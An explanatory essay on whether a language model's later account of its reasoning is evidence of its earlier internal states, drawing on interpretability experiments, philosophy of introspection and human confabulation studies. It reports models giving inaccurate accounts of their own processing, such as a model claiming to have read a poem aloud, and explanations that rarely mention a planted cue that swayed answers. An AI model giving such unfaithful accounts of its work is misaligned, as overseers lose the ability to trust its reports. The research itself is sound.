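# Later self-reports as evidence of what a system represented earlier

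## What it means for a later account to reveal an earlier representation

A later account is what a person or an AI language model says about earlier processing once that processing is over, such as a chatbot's explanation of how it arrived at an answer. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued over how far to trust such accounts in people. Language models give researchers a new way to study the question, because they can record a model's processing, alter it, and compare it with what the model writes afterwards. A later account is sometimes evidence of what the system represented at the time and sometimes a plausible story that the system puts together later, and the wording may be the same in both cases.

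Suppose a user prompts a model with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completes it with "Austin". When the user asks how it reached that answer, the model writes that it first thought of Texas and then of its capital.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes that sentence. They built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. They then drew an attribution graph, a map of how the substitute's features contributed to the output, directly or through other features. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the word "Austin". A map of a substitute proves little about the original,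 so they also tested the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, which they had found by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

So there was a Texas state, and the answer ran through it, at least in part; a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin operated alongside. (The example is also a success story. The method gave its inventors satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.)

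If Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "I first thought of Texas", the sentence would therefore be true, but its earlier representation of Texas would not necessarily have caused it to write that. Anyone can infer the missing step from the question and answer, even without knowing anything about the model. A model that had memorised the pair Dallas and Austin, without representing Texas in between, would very likely write the same sentence.

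### How a transformer stores its earlier computation

A later account can come from the earlier state only if part of that state survives until the user asks. Much of it does survive in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After every layer, each token has an activation, which is a list of numbers. Google's open model Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers, and each activation contains 2,560 numbers. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) displays a run of this model as a grid, with a column for each token's position in the text, a row for each layer and an activation in each cell.

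Some components of a layer work within a single column, while attention moves information between columns. Each layer has many small units called attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three shorter lists from every cell: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and adds the values to the current cell in proportion to those weights. Because information flows only forward through the text, the keys and values at "Dallas" stay the same as the conversation grows. The software that runs the model saves them in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new word.

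When the user asks "How did you get that?", each layer processing the new words can use the keys and values it produced earlier at "Dallas". If those keys and values encoded "Texas", the layer can retrieve it, but it may not. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) points out that an explanation comes from a further pass through the network, and nothing guarantees that this pass uses the state that produced the answer.

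There is evidence that a later report can draw on an earlier internal state. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) took a fixed first turn of conversation and added a concept vector, a direction in activation space associated with a concept such as "bread", only while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was filling its cache for that turn. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text was identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the replies had to come through the cache. With suitable prompting, the difference was large. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found one or two attention heads in each of three smaller models that help pick out which earlier position an experimenter has disturbed. When they redirected those heads to another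 position, the models most often named that position instead. Both studies used disturbances planted by experimenters, and a model could have the machinery to report those and still answer an ordinary question about Texas without using it.

### When a state represents something

Calling the thing in the Dallas cell a "Texas state" needs some justification, because the word "representation" covers claims of very different strength. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a weak sense in which an internal state represents anything it carries information about, even if nothing uses that information. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents excitement. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations, can establish representation only in this weak sense.

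In neuroscience, *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) warns that decoding information from brain activity shows only that the information is present, and that calling it a representation adds the claim that other brain regions read it out. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) uses this result to argue for separating the claim that information is present from the claim that it is read out.

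The stronger sense of "representation" is the useful one for asking what a later account reveals. In this sense, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that later processing uses as information about it. Showing that one exists requires reading the information out, then changing the state and checking whether what follows changes to match. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also requires that the state be able to misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits this condition on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. The disagreement matters little here, but errors are a useful test. If a model represents Dallas as being in California and then names the wrong state capital, the error is a sign that the representation affected the answer.

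Zahedi and colleagues carried out both steps on Gemma. They gave the word "Texas" a direction in activation space: the one that, averaged over many contexts, most increases the model's tendency to write "Texas" at that point or later. The same method gives a direction for "California". To swap one for the other in a cell with activation $h$, they computed

$$h' = h - (h\cdot \hat d_{\text{Tex}})\,\hat d_{\text{Tex}} + s\,|h\cdot \hat d_{\text{Tex}}|\,\hat d_{\text{Cal}}$$

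The two $\hat d$ terms are the directions, each of length one. The subtraction removes however much "Texas" the cell contains, and the last term adds $s$ times as much "California" (with $s=4$ in the experiment), leaving the rest of the cell unchanged. Across 40 pairs of American cities, this swap at the city's own position produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, while random edits never did.

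"Texas" can also be read at the last word of the prompt, from layer 23 upward. Making the same swap there produced the new capital for at most 8% of pairs, and on the Dallas prompt the model wrote "California" rather than a capital. A probe would find "Texas" at both positions, but the model works out the capital from the representation at "Dallas".

Readings can also make it look as if a model skipped a step that it used. For cities outside the United States, swapping the country redirected the answer for 98% of pairs, even though the capital usually became readable no later than the country did, as one would expect if the model had memorised the link between city and capital.

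Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) includes a test for middle steps that a model uses but never writes down. The test used 50 two-step factual prompts, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed its answer to that prompt from 8 to 6. With swap targets chosen at random from the same category, the matching new answer ranked first in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap failed often enough that a usable middle step shouldn't be assumed in a given case without checking.

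A changed output is not conclusive on its own either. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions stating that an expert had settled on a particular wrong option, then looked for a trace of this cue in the pass that explains the answer. In one model, editing along a "cue" direction had a clear effect, larger than the effect of editing along a random direction of matched geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of the apparent sensitivity to the cue had little to do with which option the cue named.

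### Three routes to the same sentence

Even if the model represented Texas internally and used that representation, it could arrive at the report "I first thought of Texas" in more than one way.

A model's later account can draw on state stored earlier. For example, when the model has already worked out "Texas" in the middle layers at "Dallas", attention at later positions retrieves information from those layers, and that information shapes the reply.

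The model can recompute "Texas" while it writes the explanation, much as it did the first time, because the word "Dallas" and the question about its state are still in the conversation. An account produced this way is still some evidence, since the same network working on the same text may well go through the same middle step again, in which case the account will be right. But the account will miss anything about the first run that the text does not determine, such as an activation that someone altered.

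The model can instead infer the step from its own output and general knowledge. The transcript contains "Austin," Austin is the capital of Texas, and explanations of geography answers usually mention the state. A different model or a person reading the transcript could make the same inference equally well.

There is no sharp boundary between reading and recomputing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a spectrum of ways a model might tell whether it meant to write a certain word, from attending to the raw input to attending to a late-layer state that already encodes the intended word. Attending to a half-processed Dallas cell would fall in between.

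Two results show how much a system can achieve without reading any stored state. In one apparent test of self-knowledge, models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers derive from the models' own hidden states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that classifiers with access only to the input text matched the models' predictions. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) similarly points out that a third party could, by prompting, make the same assessment that a model makes of its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are.

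To separate the routes in the Dallas case, an experimenter would have to make them give different answers. If the experimenter only swaps "California" into the Dallas cell, the model answers "Sacramento", and anyone could infer California from that. The experimenter would also have to prefill the reply with "Austin", as if the model had written it. Every visible word would then point to Texas, and only the stored activations would point to California. An account that mentions California would be hard to explain except by the model reading those activations. An account that mentions Texas would fit both recomputation and inference, and the model might still have been able to read the state if asked a different question.

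### Four criteria for a report

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, who also led the Dallas study, proposed four criteria for saying that a model is aware of some aspect of its internal state. The criteria come from experiments that planted concepts in Claude models and tested whether the models detected them.

Accuracy requires that the description be correct. Models fail it when they claim knowledge they lack, or when they misdescribe how they do arithmetic.

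Grounding requires that the description depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it writes this because of its training, not because it inspected its architecture. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes a case that is harder to spot. Developers train a model toward some disposition, such as taking risks, and the model then describes itself as a risk-taker. The description is accurate and appeared together with the disposition, but the same training data may have produced each separately, with neither causing the other.

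Internality requires that the earlier representation influence the later account inside the system, not through text the model has already written. In Lindsey's example of a failure, experimenters steer a model to obsess about a concept, and the model recognises the obsession after reading a few of its own sentences. Zou and colleagues guard against this by scoring only the first token of the reply, when the model has no words of its own to read. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), however, accepts a self-report that a model reaches by reasoning in its output as a minimal form of introspection.

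The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the report to come from an internal state that represents the first state, rather than from a direct translation of the first state into words. Imagine that an experimenter stimulates whatever makes a model write "love" while asking what it is thinking about. The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The report is accurate and grounded, and the influence was internal, but the model did not register that it had a thought about love before the word appeared. Lindsey does not demonstrate metacognitive representations directly. The experiments test for them indirectly by asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought, since a "yes" requires a step beyond the impulse to name the concept.

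These are criteria for introspection, and a later account can be evidence about the past without meeting all of them. If the stored "Texas" state directly caused the word "Texas" to appear in the later account, with no metacognitive step in between, the account would fail Lindsey's last test but still be excellent evidence that the state had been there. Grounding is still necessary, and the later account must depend on the state the system was in when it gave its original answer. If the follow-up question newly activates a "Texas" representation, an account that depends on that one is evidence only of the system's present state.

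### Weighing a report

Grounding comes in degrees, and Bayes' rule turns the degree into a weight. Write "present" for the hypothesis that the state existed during the original processing:

$$\frac{P(\text{present}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{present})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{absent})}$$

The odds that the state was present, given the report, equal the odds before hearing the report multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is with the state than without it. The report's fluency or detail matters only if it changes this ratio.

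This calculation uses invented numbers for the Dallas example. Before asking for an account, an investigator gives even odds that the model reached its answer by way of Texas. A model that did so mentions Texas in its later account 90% of the time. A model that used a memorised shortcut mentions it 85% of the time, because the text makes it the obvious thing to write. If the account mentions Texas, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.85, about 1.06, and the probability that the Texas representation was present rises from 50% to 51%. If the account omits Texas, the ratio is 0.10/0.15, about 0.67, and the probability falls to 40%. An omission changes the estimate more than a mention does because nearly every model would mention Texas either way. Both changes depend on the difference of five percentage points between the two mention rates, which someone would have to measure.

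The measured figures are quite different when the text gives no hint of the state. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1, at the best layer and strength, detected and named a planted concept in about 20% of trials and made no false claims in 100 trials with nothing planted. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, so the likelihood ratio for a report is roughly 7 or more, which raises a probability of 50% to at least 87%. A failure to report is much weaker evidence, with a ratio of about 0.8, which lowers 50% to about 44%. These figures hold for strong artificial states at settings the experimenter tuned, and there is no reason to assume they apply to an ordinary middle step like Texas.

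A model's silence about an influence can be even weaker evidence. Eftekharizadeh's cue raised three models' rate of choosing the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet in three of the four models tested, the explanations attributed the answer to the cue in at most 1.8% of items. When a model so rarely mentions an influence that affects its answers, an omission is almost no evidence about whether the influence was present. This may be partly because reports draw on only some of what a model represents. In the Anthropic work on two-step prompts, replacing "Spanish" with "French" among the states that feed verbal report changed Sonnet 4.5's answer when asked which language a passage was in, but when told to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

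The ratio also depends on the prompt. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked their question without explanation, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, a ratio of about 1.5. When they added a document on how a model might access its earlier states, the probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%, a ratio of about 50. The model and the concepts in its cache were the same in both cases.

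## Philosophical arguments about knowing one's own past thinking

In 1830 the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that nobody can observe their own reasoning as it happens. "The thinker cannot divide himself into two", he wrote, with one part reasoning while the other watches. Observation needs an observer and something to observe, and here both would be the same organ. Overgaard (2008) recounts in *Introspection* that Comte also made a practical objection, that self-observation would produce unreliable and conflicting data even if it were possible.

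The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865), replied to Comte that a mind can attend to the memory of a thought the moment after it has passed. In 1890 the American psychologist William James gave the same reply, which treats introspection as retrospection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), James accepted Comte's point about thoughts in progress and recommended looking back at them very soon after they end.

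If Comte is right, an account given during the reasoning is worthless because it isn't based on any observation. A milder version of his worry is that watching a thought changes it. Mill and James avoid both problems by examining a thought afterward, but they then have to rely on memory, which is prone to errors. The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt described two of these errors. First, going over a memory never recovers an element it has lost. Second, association can add elements that weren't there, so people confuse the memory of one process with the memory of another. Someone explaining how they reasoned from Dallas to Austin may have forgotten that they thought of Texas, or may add that step because they associate the three names.

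Both errors presumably grow with time, so the delay in James's method should be as short as possible. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people beepers that sound at long intervals during an ordinary day, and asks what was in their minds just before the beep. The beep has to be a surprise, because people who expected it would have to avoid watching their thoughts while they waited. Most philosophers now use "introspection" only for states that are current or just past. Someone who says they were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk is remembering, and can introspect at most the memory.

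Overgaard sees a difficulty in James's solution. If the memory is conscious while someone examines it, they are observing a current conscious state, and Comte's objection applies again. If it is unconscious, attending to it would presumably make it conscious. This is less of a problem for using later accounts as evidence than for James's answer to Comte. People report from memory whether or not they can "observe" the memory, and their reports are informative to the extent that the memory preserved the thought.

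Asking a language model about an answer it has already finished cannot interfere with the processing that produced the answer, because the stored keys and values do not change when new words arrive. But Wundt's two errors have close counterparts. Attention may fail to retrieve the stored state, and associations learned in training may supply a step that never took place.

### Three accounts of self-knowledge

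Philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds even in the present, and their accounts lead to different expectations about later reports.

The philosopher David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain", in which one state detects another much as an eye detects a tree. William Lycan has defended a similar view. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a mechanism that copies the content of a belief, puts "I believe that" in front of it, and stores the result as a new belief. The account allows for error because the scan and its target are separate states, and a stroke or a neurosurgeon could break the link between them. It also allows people to report things that nobody could guess from their behaviour or circumstances. A later report can be right in this way only if the result of the scan reached memory or the original state lasted until the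 scan. When the report is wrong, the account gives no reason to expect the error to sound plausible.

Peter Carruthers holds that people learn about their own beliefs and desires by interpretation, just as they learn about other people's. He makes an exception for inner speech and mental images, which he thinks people can introspect and so use as extra evidence about themselves. If he is right, a later report will be about as accurate as a well-informed observer's guess, and both will be wrong when the obvious interpretation is false.

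Alex Byrne argues that people learn what they believe by considering the world rather than their own minds. Asked whether you believe that there will be a third world war, you think about international politics. Byrne's rule for belief is: if P, believe that you believe that P. He has separate accounts for intention, thinking, seeing and desire. The rule works well for present beliefs, because someone who concludes that P is true thereby believes it. It works badly for past beliefs, because someone who has since changed their mind will attribute their current view to their earlier self. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, methods like this one presumably cannot reach past thoughts, and tracing back a recent stream of thought must involve some kind of tracking.

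The Dallas example can distinguish the three accounts, if we extend theories about people to a language model. In one test, an experimenter swaps "California" into the cell at "Dallas" and prefills the answer "Austin". In another, the experimenter leaves the activations alone and prefills "Sacramento". Each account predicts which state the model will mention when asked how it reached its answer.

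| Account | "California" swapped in, "Austin" prefilled | Activations untouched, "Sacramento" prefilled |
|---|---|---|
| Inner sense (Armstrong, Lycan) | California | Texas |
| Self-interpretation (Carruthers) | Texas | California |
| Looking at the world (Byrne) | Texas | Texas |

An interpreter who sees "Sacramento" in the transcript infers that the model placed Dallas in California, but someone who only asks where Dallas is will answer Texas, whatever the transcript contains. The prediction for Byrne in the first test assumes that the model works out Dallas's state again from the words. If it used the altered cell instead, it would answer California, and the test could not show whether it had looked at the world or scanned.

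The evidence from people is mixed. The psychologist Alison Gopnik points out that children become able to attribute false beliefs to their past selves no earlier than to other people, even when an experimenter tricked them only a moment before. She takes this as support for the interpretive view, although a child following Byrne's rule would make the same mistake. Nichols and Stich argue that autistic people theorise poorly about minds yet describe their own mental states in autobiographies, and that people with schizophrenia show the reverse pattern. If they are right, scanning and interpreting are separate abilities, but their reading of both groups is disputed. A single report may also draw on several methods, in which case one accurate report is weak evidence of which method produced the next.

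### How much a definition should demand

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Their definition does not require introspection to be direct or conscious, because they draw on philosophers who think that people understand themselves by applying their theory of other minds to themselves.

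Comsa and Shanahan give one case that fails the definition and one that meets it. In the first, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. It listed six steps, including that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had not done. Some of the other steps can be read more charitably. For example, "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to activations that represent those characteristics. But Comsa and Shanahan judge that the model was most likely imitating what human writers say, with no relevant link between its states and the report.

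The successful case concerns temperature, which has no direct human counterpart, so a correct report can't just copy what people say about themselves. When asked directly, Gemini 1.0 Pro usually denied having a temperature setting. Comsa and Shanahan then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from the result. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. At a high setting, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. The temperature affected the sentence, and the model reasoned from the sentence to its report. Comsa and Shanahan consider this chain sufficient. They use the examples to illustrate a concept and don't claim to show how often the model reports its temperature correctly.

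In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues argue that a self-report can be correct and caused by the state it describes without being introspection. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, shows them the reading when they wake, and asks whether they have a fever. Their body temperature causes their correct answer, yet nobody would call the answer introspective. Song and colleagues want a definition that keeps what would make introspection useful, its ability to replace an outside evaluator. They therefore count a process as introspection only if it is a more reliable guide to a system's internal states than any method an outsider without special knowledge of the case could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process need not be perfectly reliable. A model that judges its own sampling temperature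 from a sentence it wrote does not meet this definition, since anyone can read the sentence. In their experiments, models judged their own temperature no better than they judged another model's.

This is a form of privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which builds on Song and colleagues' criterion, illustrates it with hunger, since you know whether you are hungry without watching what you do.

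However, tying introspection to the amount of computation required has odd results. Suppose a third party already has a probe that can detect "Texas" in a cell of Gemma-3-4B. Using it takes about 2,560 multiplications, one for each number in the activation, while the model needs billions to write one word of its report. If the probe is at least as reliable, the report is not introspection. If nobody has yet trained the probe, the same report may qualify, depending on whether the computation needed to train it counts and whether knowing which cell to read is "special knowledge". Song and colleagues acknowledge that their definition will not match every intuition about extreme cases, and they allow an amendment excluding very low-level states, such as the value of one neuron. Comparing the computation required is sensible for someone deciding whether to question a model or inspect it. But the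 truth of the report does not depend on that comparison, and building a more efficient probe does not make a model's account of an earlier state worse evidence.

### A rule that prints a true sentence

Privileged access is one of two conditions that Singh and colleagues set for introspection in the strong sense. It requires that the report depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. They compare the report with what can be recovered from the input, so they don't need to count multiplications. By this standard, the classifiers that matched models' predictions from the text alone showed that those predictions did not require privileged access. Experiments that plant a concept in the activations meet the condition by design, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise treats Lindsey's experiment of this kind as demonstrating privileged access.

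Even so, privileged access is not sufficient for introspection, because a language model uses hidden states in everything it does. When it labels a film review as negative, it reads out an internal representation of the review's sentiment, and nobody takes that as introspection. A model could also predict its own behaviour by internally working out the answer it would give and reading off some property of that answer. An observer with only the prompt could not do this, but the model would still just be answering the question, without representing its own act of answering.

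This is why a report must also meet the other condition, second-order computation. It must come from states that represent something about the system's first-order states, for example that its answer was a guess. This is close to the metacognitive representation that Lindsey requires. Singh and colleagues compare second-order computation to reflection in programming. A reflective program uses the values in its memory, as an ordinary program does, but it can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

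Their example of a system that lacks second-order computation is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a state, meaning its overall size, exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could detect planted concepts quite well. If an experimenter adds a vector $v$ to an activation $h$, the new norm is given by

$$\|h+v\|^2=\|h\|^2+2\,h\cdot v+\|v\|^2$$

When $v$ points in a direction unrelated to $h$, the middle term is close to zero and the norm increases. To use invented numbers, adding a vector of norm 75 to an activation of norm 100 produces a state of norm 125. If ordinary activations stay below 110, a threshold of 110 detects every such addition and gives no false positives.

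The printed sentence would be true, and it would depend on the alteration through a process inside the system. But the rule responds only to the size of the activation, and it would work the same way whatever sentence it printed. It would also print the sentence when an unaltered activation happened to be unusually large, and it would miss an alteration that changed the direction of a state but not its size.

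Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this rule from a genuine monitor within the range where both give correct reports. Singh and colleagues compare the rule's detector to the bimetallic strip in an old thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes. The strip's shape varies with temperature, but calling it a representation of temperature adds nothing unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. They suggest three kinds of stronger evidence for second-order computation. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Later processing should use it as information about the model's own processing, for instance to hedge an answer. The state should also track abnormality when its usual cue, activation size, does not, so an experimenter would test it on large activations that nobody altered and on alterations that leave the size unchanged.

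Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Their experiments used prompts that pushed a model toward a concept without directly changing its activations. Even if a model could distinguish such prompting from a direct change to its activations, that ability alone would not meet the condition. They think the evidence is too weak to support Lindsey's conclusion that models can track interventions on their internal states. They do not attribute the strong notion of introspection to Lindsey, who claims only a limited, "functional" and highly unreliable form of introspective awareness, but they also object to the stronger reading that the term "introspective awareness" invites.

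The threshold rule provides better evidence about the past than it seems to, because an investigator who knows that ordinary activations have norms below 110 can conclude from the printed sentence that something enlarged the state. But relying on the rule is risky where nobody has tested it. It will miss new kinds of alteration that don't raise the norm, which a monitor that represented alterations as such should detect.

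### The missing subject

Some philosophers think this discussion should first ask whether there is anyone to do the introspecting. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova (2025) argues that language models lack a subject that persists from the original state to the report. A model can play an introspecting character, but a fictional character's diary doesn't show that the character exists or ever introspected. She draws on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who notes that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, and that different steps may run in different data centres. On her account, the steps are held together by a written record that the system rereads each time. Even Derek Parfit, who thought there was little more to personal identity than psychological continuity, required the right kind of causal connection between earlier and later states, and Zakharova thinks a transcript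 cannot provide it.

The claim about the written record is too strong, because the concepts that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues planted in a model changed its later replies through the cache alone. A different data centre could compute those replies with the same result, as long as it received the cache. But software may discard the cache between turns and rebuild it from the transcript. For an unaltered model, the rebuilt cache will be practically the same, since the same network is processing the same text. An alteration made only during the first run will be lost. Parfit's theory leaves open whether a state rebuilt in this way counts as a memory of the first run.

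Comsa and Shanahan raise a related worry that matters more in practice. A model given the transcript of another model's conversation will continue it as if it had been there. If asked why it gave an earlier answer, it will explain an answer that the other model gave. Comsa and Shanahan tried to limit this problem by getting the text and the self-report in a single response.

Zakharova offers a different argument for readers who accept a subject that lasts only for an instant. A person can be wrong about whether they are hungry, but the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that someone who feels hunger in the usual way cannot be wrong about whose hunger it is. A model judging its temperature from a sentence about elephants can be wrong about whose temperature it is judging, because it could judge another model's sentence in the same way. A person who infers from a muddled paragraph they once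 wrote that the writer must have been anxious could make the same kind of mistake. The argument works against the temperature case because the evidence there is public text. It does not obviously apply to a report that depends on a stored activation, which the transcript does not reveal.

Zakharova's last argument is that a definition of introspection like Comsa and Shanahan's is too broad. It would include a smart heating system whose thermostats monitor every room, adjust to one another and send updates to the owner's phone. Such a system monitors itself and reports on its states, but it doesn't introspect. Cappelen and Dever (2024) are less strict, arguing in *Introspective Machines* that language models may have genuine introspective abilities and could even surpass people at introspection.

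This dispute matters little when the question is only what a system represented. The thermostats, for example, lack a subject, but their updates are excellent evidence of how warm the rooms were. Zakharova herself separates establishing what internal states a model has from establishing that it introspects. Her objection still supports a practical requirement that the states behind the answer be able to affect the account. If a different model writes the explanation, or someone prefilled the answer, that connection may be missing even when the explanation's use of "I" sounds natural.

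### What an account adds to the transcript

The disagreement between Comsa and Shanahan and Song and colleagues does bear on evidence once one takes the transcript into account. An investigator who asks a model to explain itself has usually read the conversation already, so the relevant likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{present},\ \text{transcript})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{absent},\ \text{transcript})}$$

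If words already in the transcript are the only link between an earlier state and the report, this ratio is 1. The temperature case comes very close to that. The setting acts after the model's last layer, on the choice of each word. It may affect the wording of the verdict itself, but otherwise the model has only the elephant sentence to go on. The verdict HIGH therefore adds almost nothing for an investigator who can judge the sentence as well as the model can. It may still help one who can't, just as an expert's opinion of a painting can help someone looking at the same painting.

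A recomputed account can do better than 1 without reading any stored state. The investigator does not know whether this particular network gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. The network's weights, the numbers fixed in training, determined the original route and also shape the account, so the account can carry information about those weights that the transcript lacks. Whether Song and colleagues might call this introspection depends on how much computation an outsider would need to run a copy of the model. Either way, the account gives the investigator evidence, but only about what the network usually does with such a text.

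Second-order computation becomes relevant when a self-report describes the part a state played as well as its content. "I got to Austin by way of Texas" is such a report, while "Texas was on my mind" needs only a path from the stored state to the word. Alvin Goldman argued similarly against Nichols and Stich that a mechanism that only copies a state's content could not tell a belief from a desire, because the two differ in what they cause and dispose a person to do.

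The Dallas prompt provides a real example of this problem. In Gemma, "Texas" is readable both at "Dallas" and at the last word of the prompt, but swapping it for another state at the last word hardly ever produced the new state's capital. Suppose the copy at the last word causes the model to write "I first thought of Texas". The report would be based on a representation that was present but did little or nothing to produce "Austin". Zahedi and colleagues could tell the two copies apart only by editing each one and observing the effect on the answer.

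## Experiments on people's explanations of why they acted

Psychologists cannot swap one thought for another in people's heads, so they change something in people's surroundings, measure how the change affects their choices, and then ask them why they chose as they did. People who deny an influence that the experiment measured, or name one that had no effect, are wrong about the causes of their choices, even if they are sincere.

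Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments of this kind and added several of their own. In the best known, interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favoured those further right. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40% of the choices, according to a 1978 paper by the same two psychologists, which Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani cite in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*.

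Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson list knit, sheerness and weave as plausible-seeming reasons for liking stockings, but they don't report how many people gave each.

Those percentages correspond to 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. Without a position effect, about 13 people would have chosen each pair, so position could have produced the pattern by changing as few as 11 of the 52 choices. Many of the people who denied that position influenced them may therefore have been right. But anyone who said their pair was better made was wrong, because the pairs were all equally well made.

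It is also unclear how position influenced the people it affected. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers look from left to right and hold off on the items they see early. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) reports a series of experiments in which the bias appeared in only one spatial arrangement. In a Californian supermarket study, shoppers took 52% of items from the middle row when a shelf had three rows of the same product. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that the hand a shopper uses matters. In an earlier experiment in a mock shop, Nakajima put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms, on a pretext, so that they would pick up items with the other. Those using their right hand took 62% of items from the rightmost row, and those using their left hand took 63% from the leftmost. If the hand also mattered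 in the stocking display, even a shopper who answered "because it was on the right" would have missed part of the cause.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection use the stocking case unfairly because they expect introspection to reveal what caused a decision, when its proper target is the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately remember comparing the fabrics and settling on the last pair without knowing why that pair seemed best. This defence is fair, but it implies that introspection may not answer the interviewers' question of why people chose as they did.

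In another experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task. Some had learned "ocean-moon", which Nisbett and Wilson expected to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when asked why they had given an answer. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

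These reasons are hard to judge one at a time. If 10% of students would have given the target answer without a cue, then about half of those who gave it after a cue would have given it anyway. For many of them, a reason such as "My mother uses Tide" could be the true explanation. The experiment shows that the students as a group left out an influence, but not which students were wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, feeling and intending, and usually know it better than an observer does. They denied that people have direct access to the process that leads from a stimulus to a response. An acquaintance of theirs, asked how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, said that he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They replied that this only raised the question of how he had remembered his uncle's surname. But if his answer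 is true, we learn from it what he represented along the way. In the same way, "I first thought of Texas" can be good evidence of a middle step even if the speaker has no idea how Dallas brought Texas to mind.

### Participants and observers

Nisbett and Wilson's central argument is that participants' reasons match those of observers who have only heard about the situation. If participants explain their behaviour by looking inward, they should be more accurate than the observers. If they instead judge what would plausibly cause such behaviour, observers from the same culture should give the same answers, including the wrong ones.

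In earlier experiments by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, people who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room were less likely to help when more people overheard it. Participants insisted that the presence of others had not affected them, which matched the predictions of people who had only heard the experiments described.

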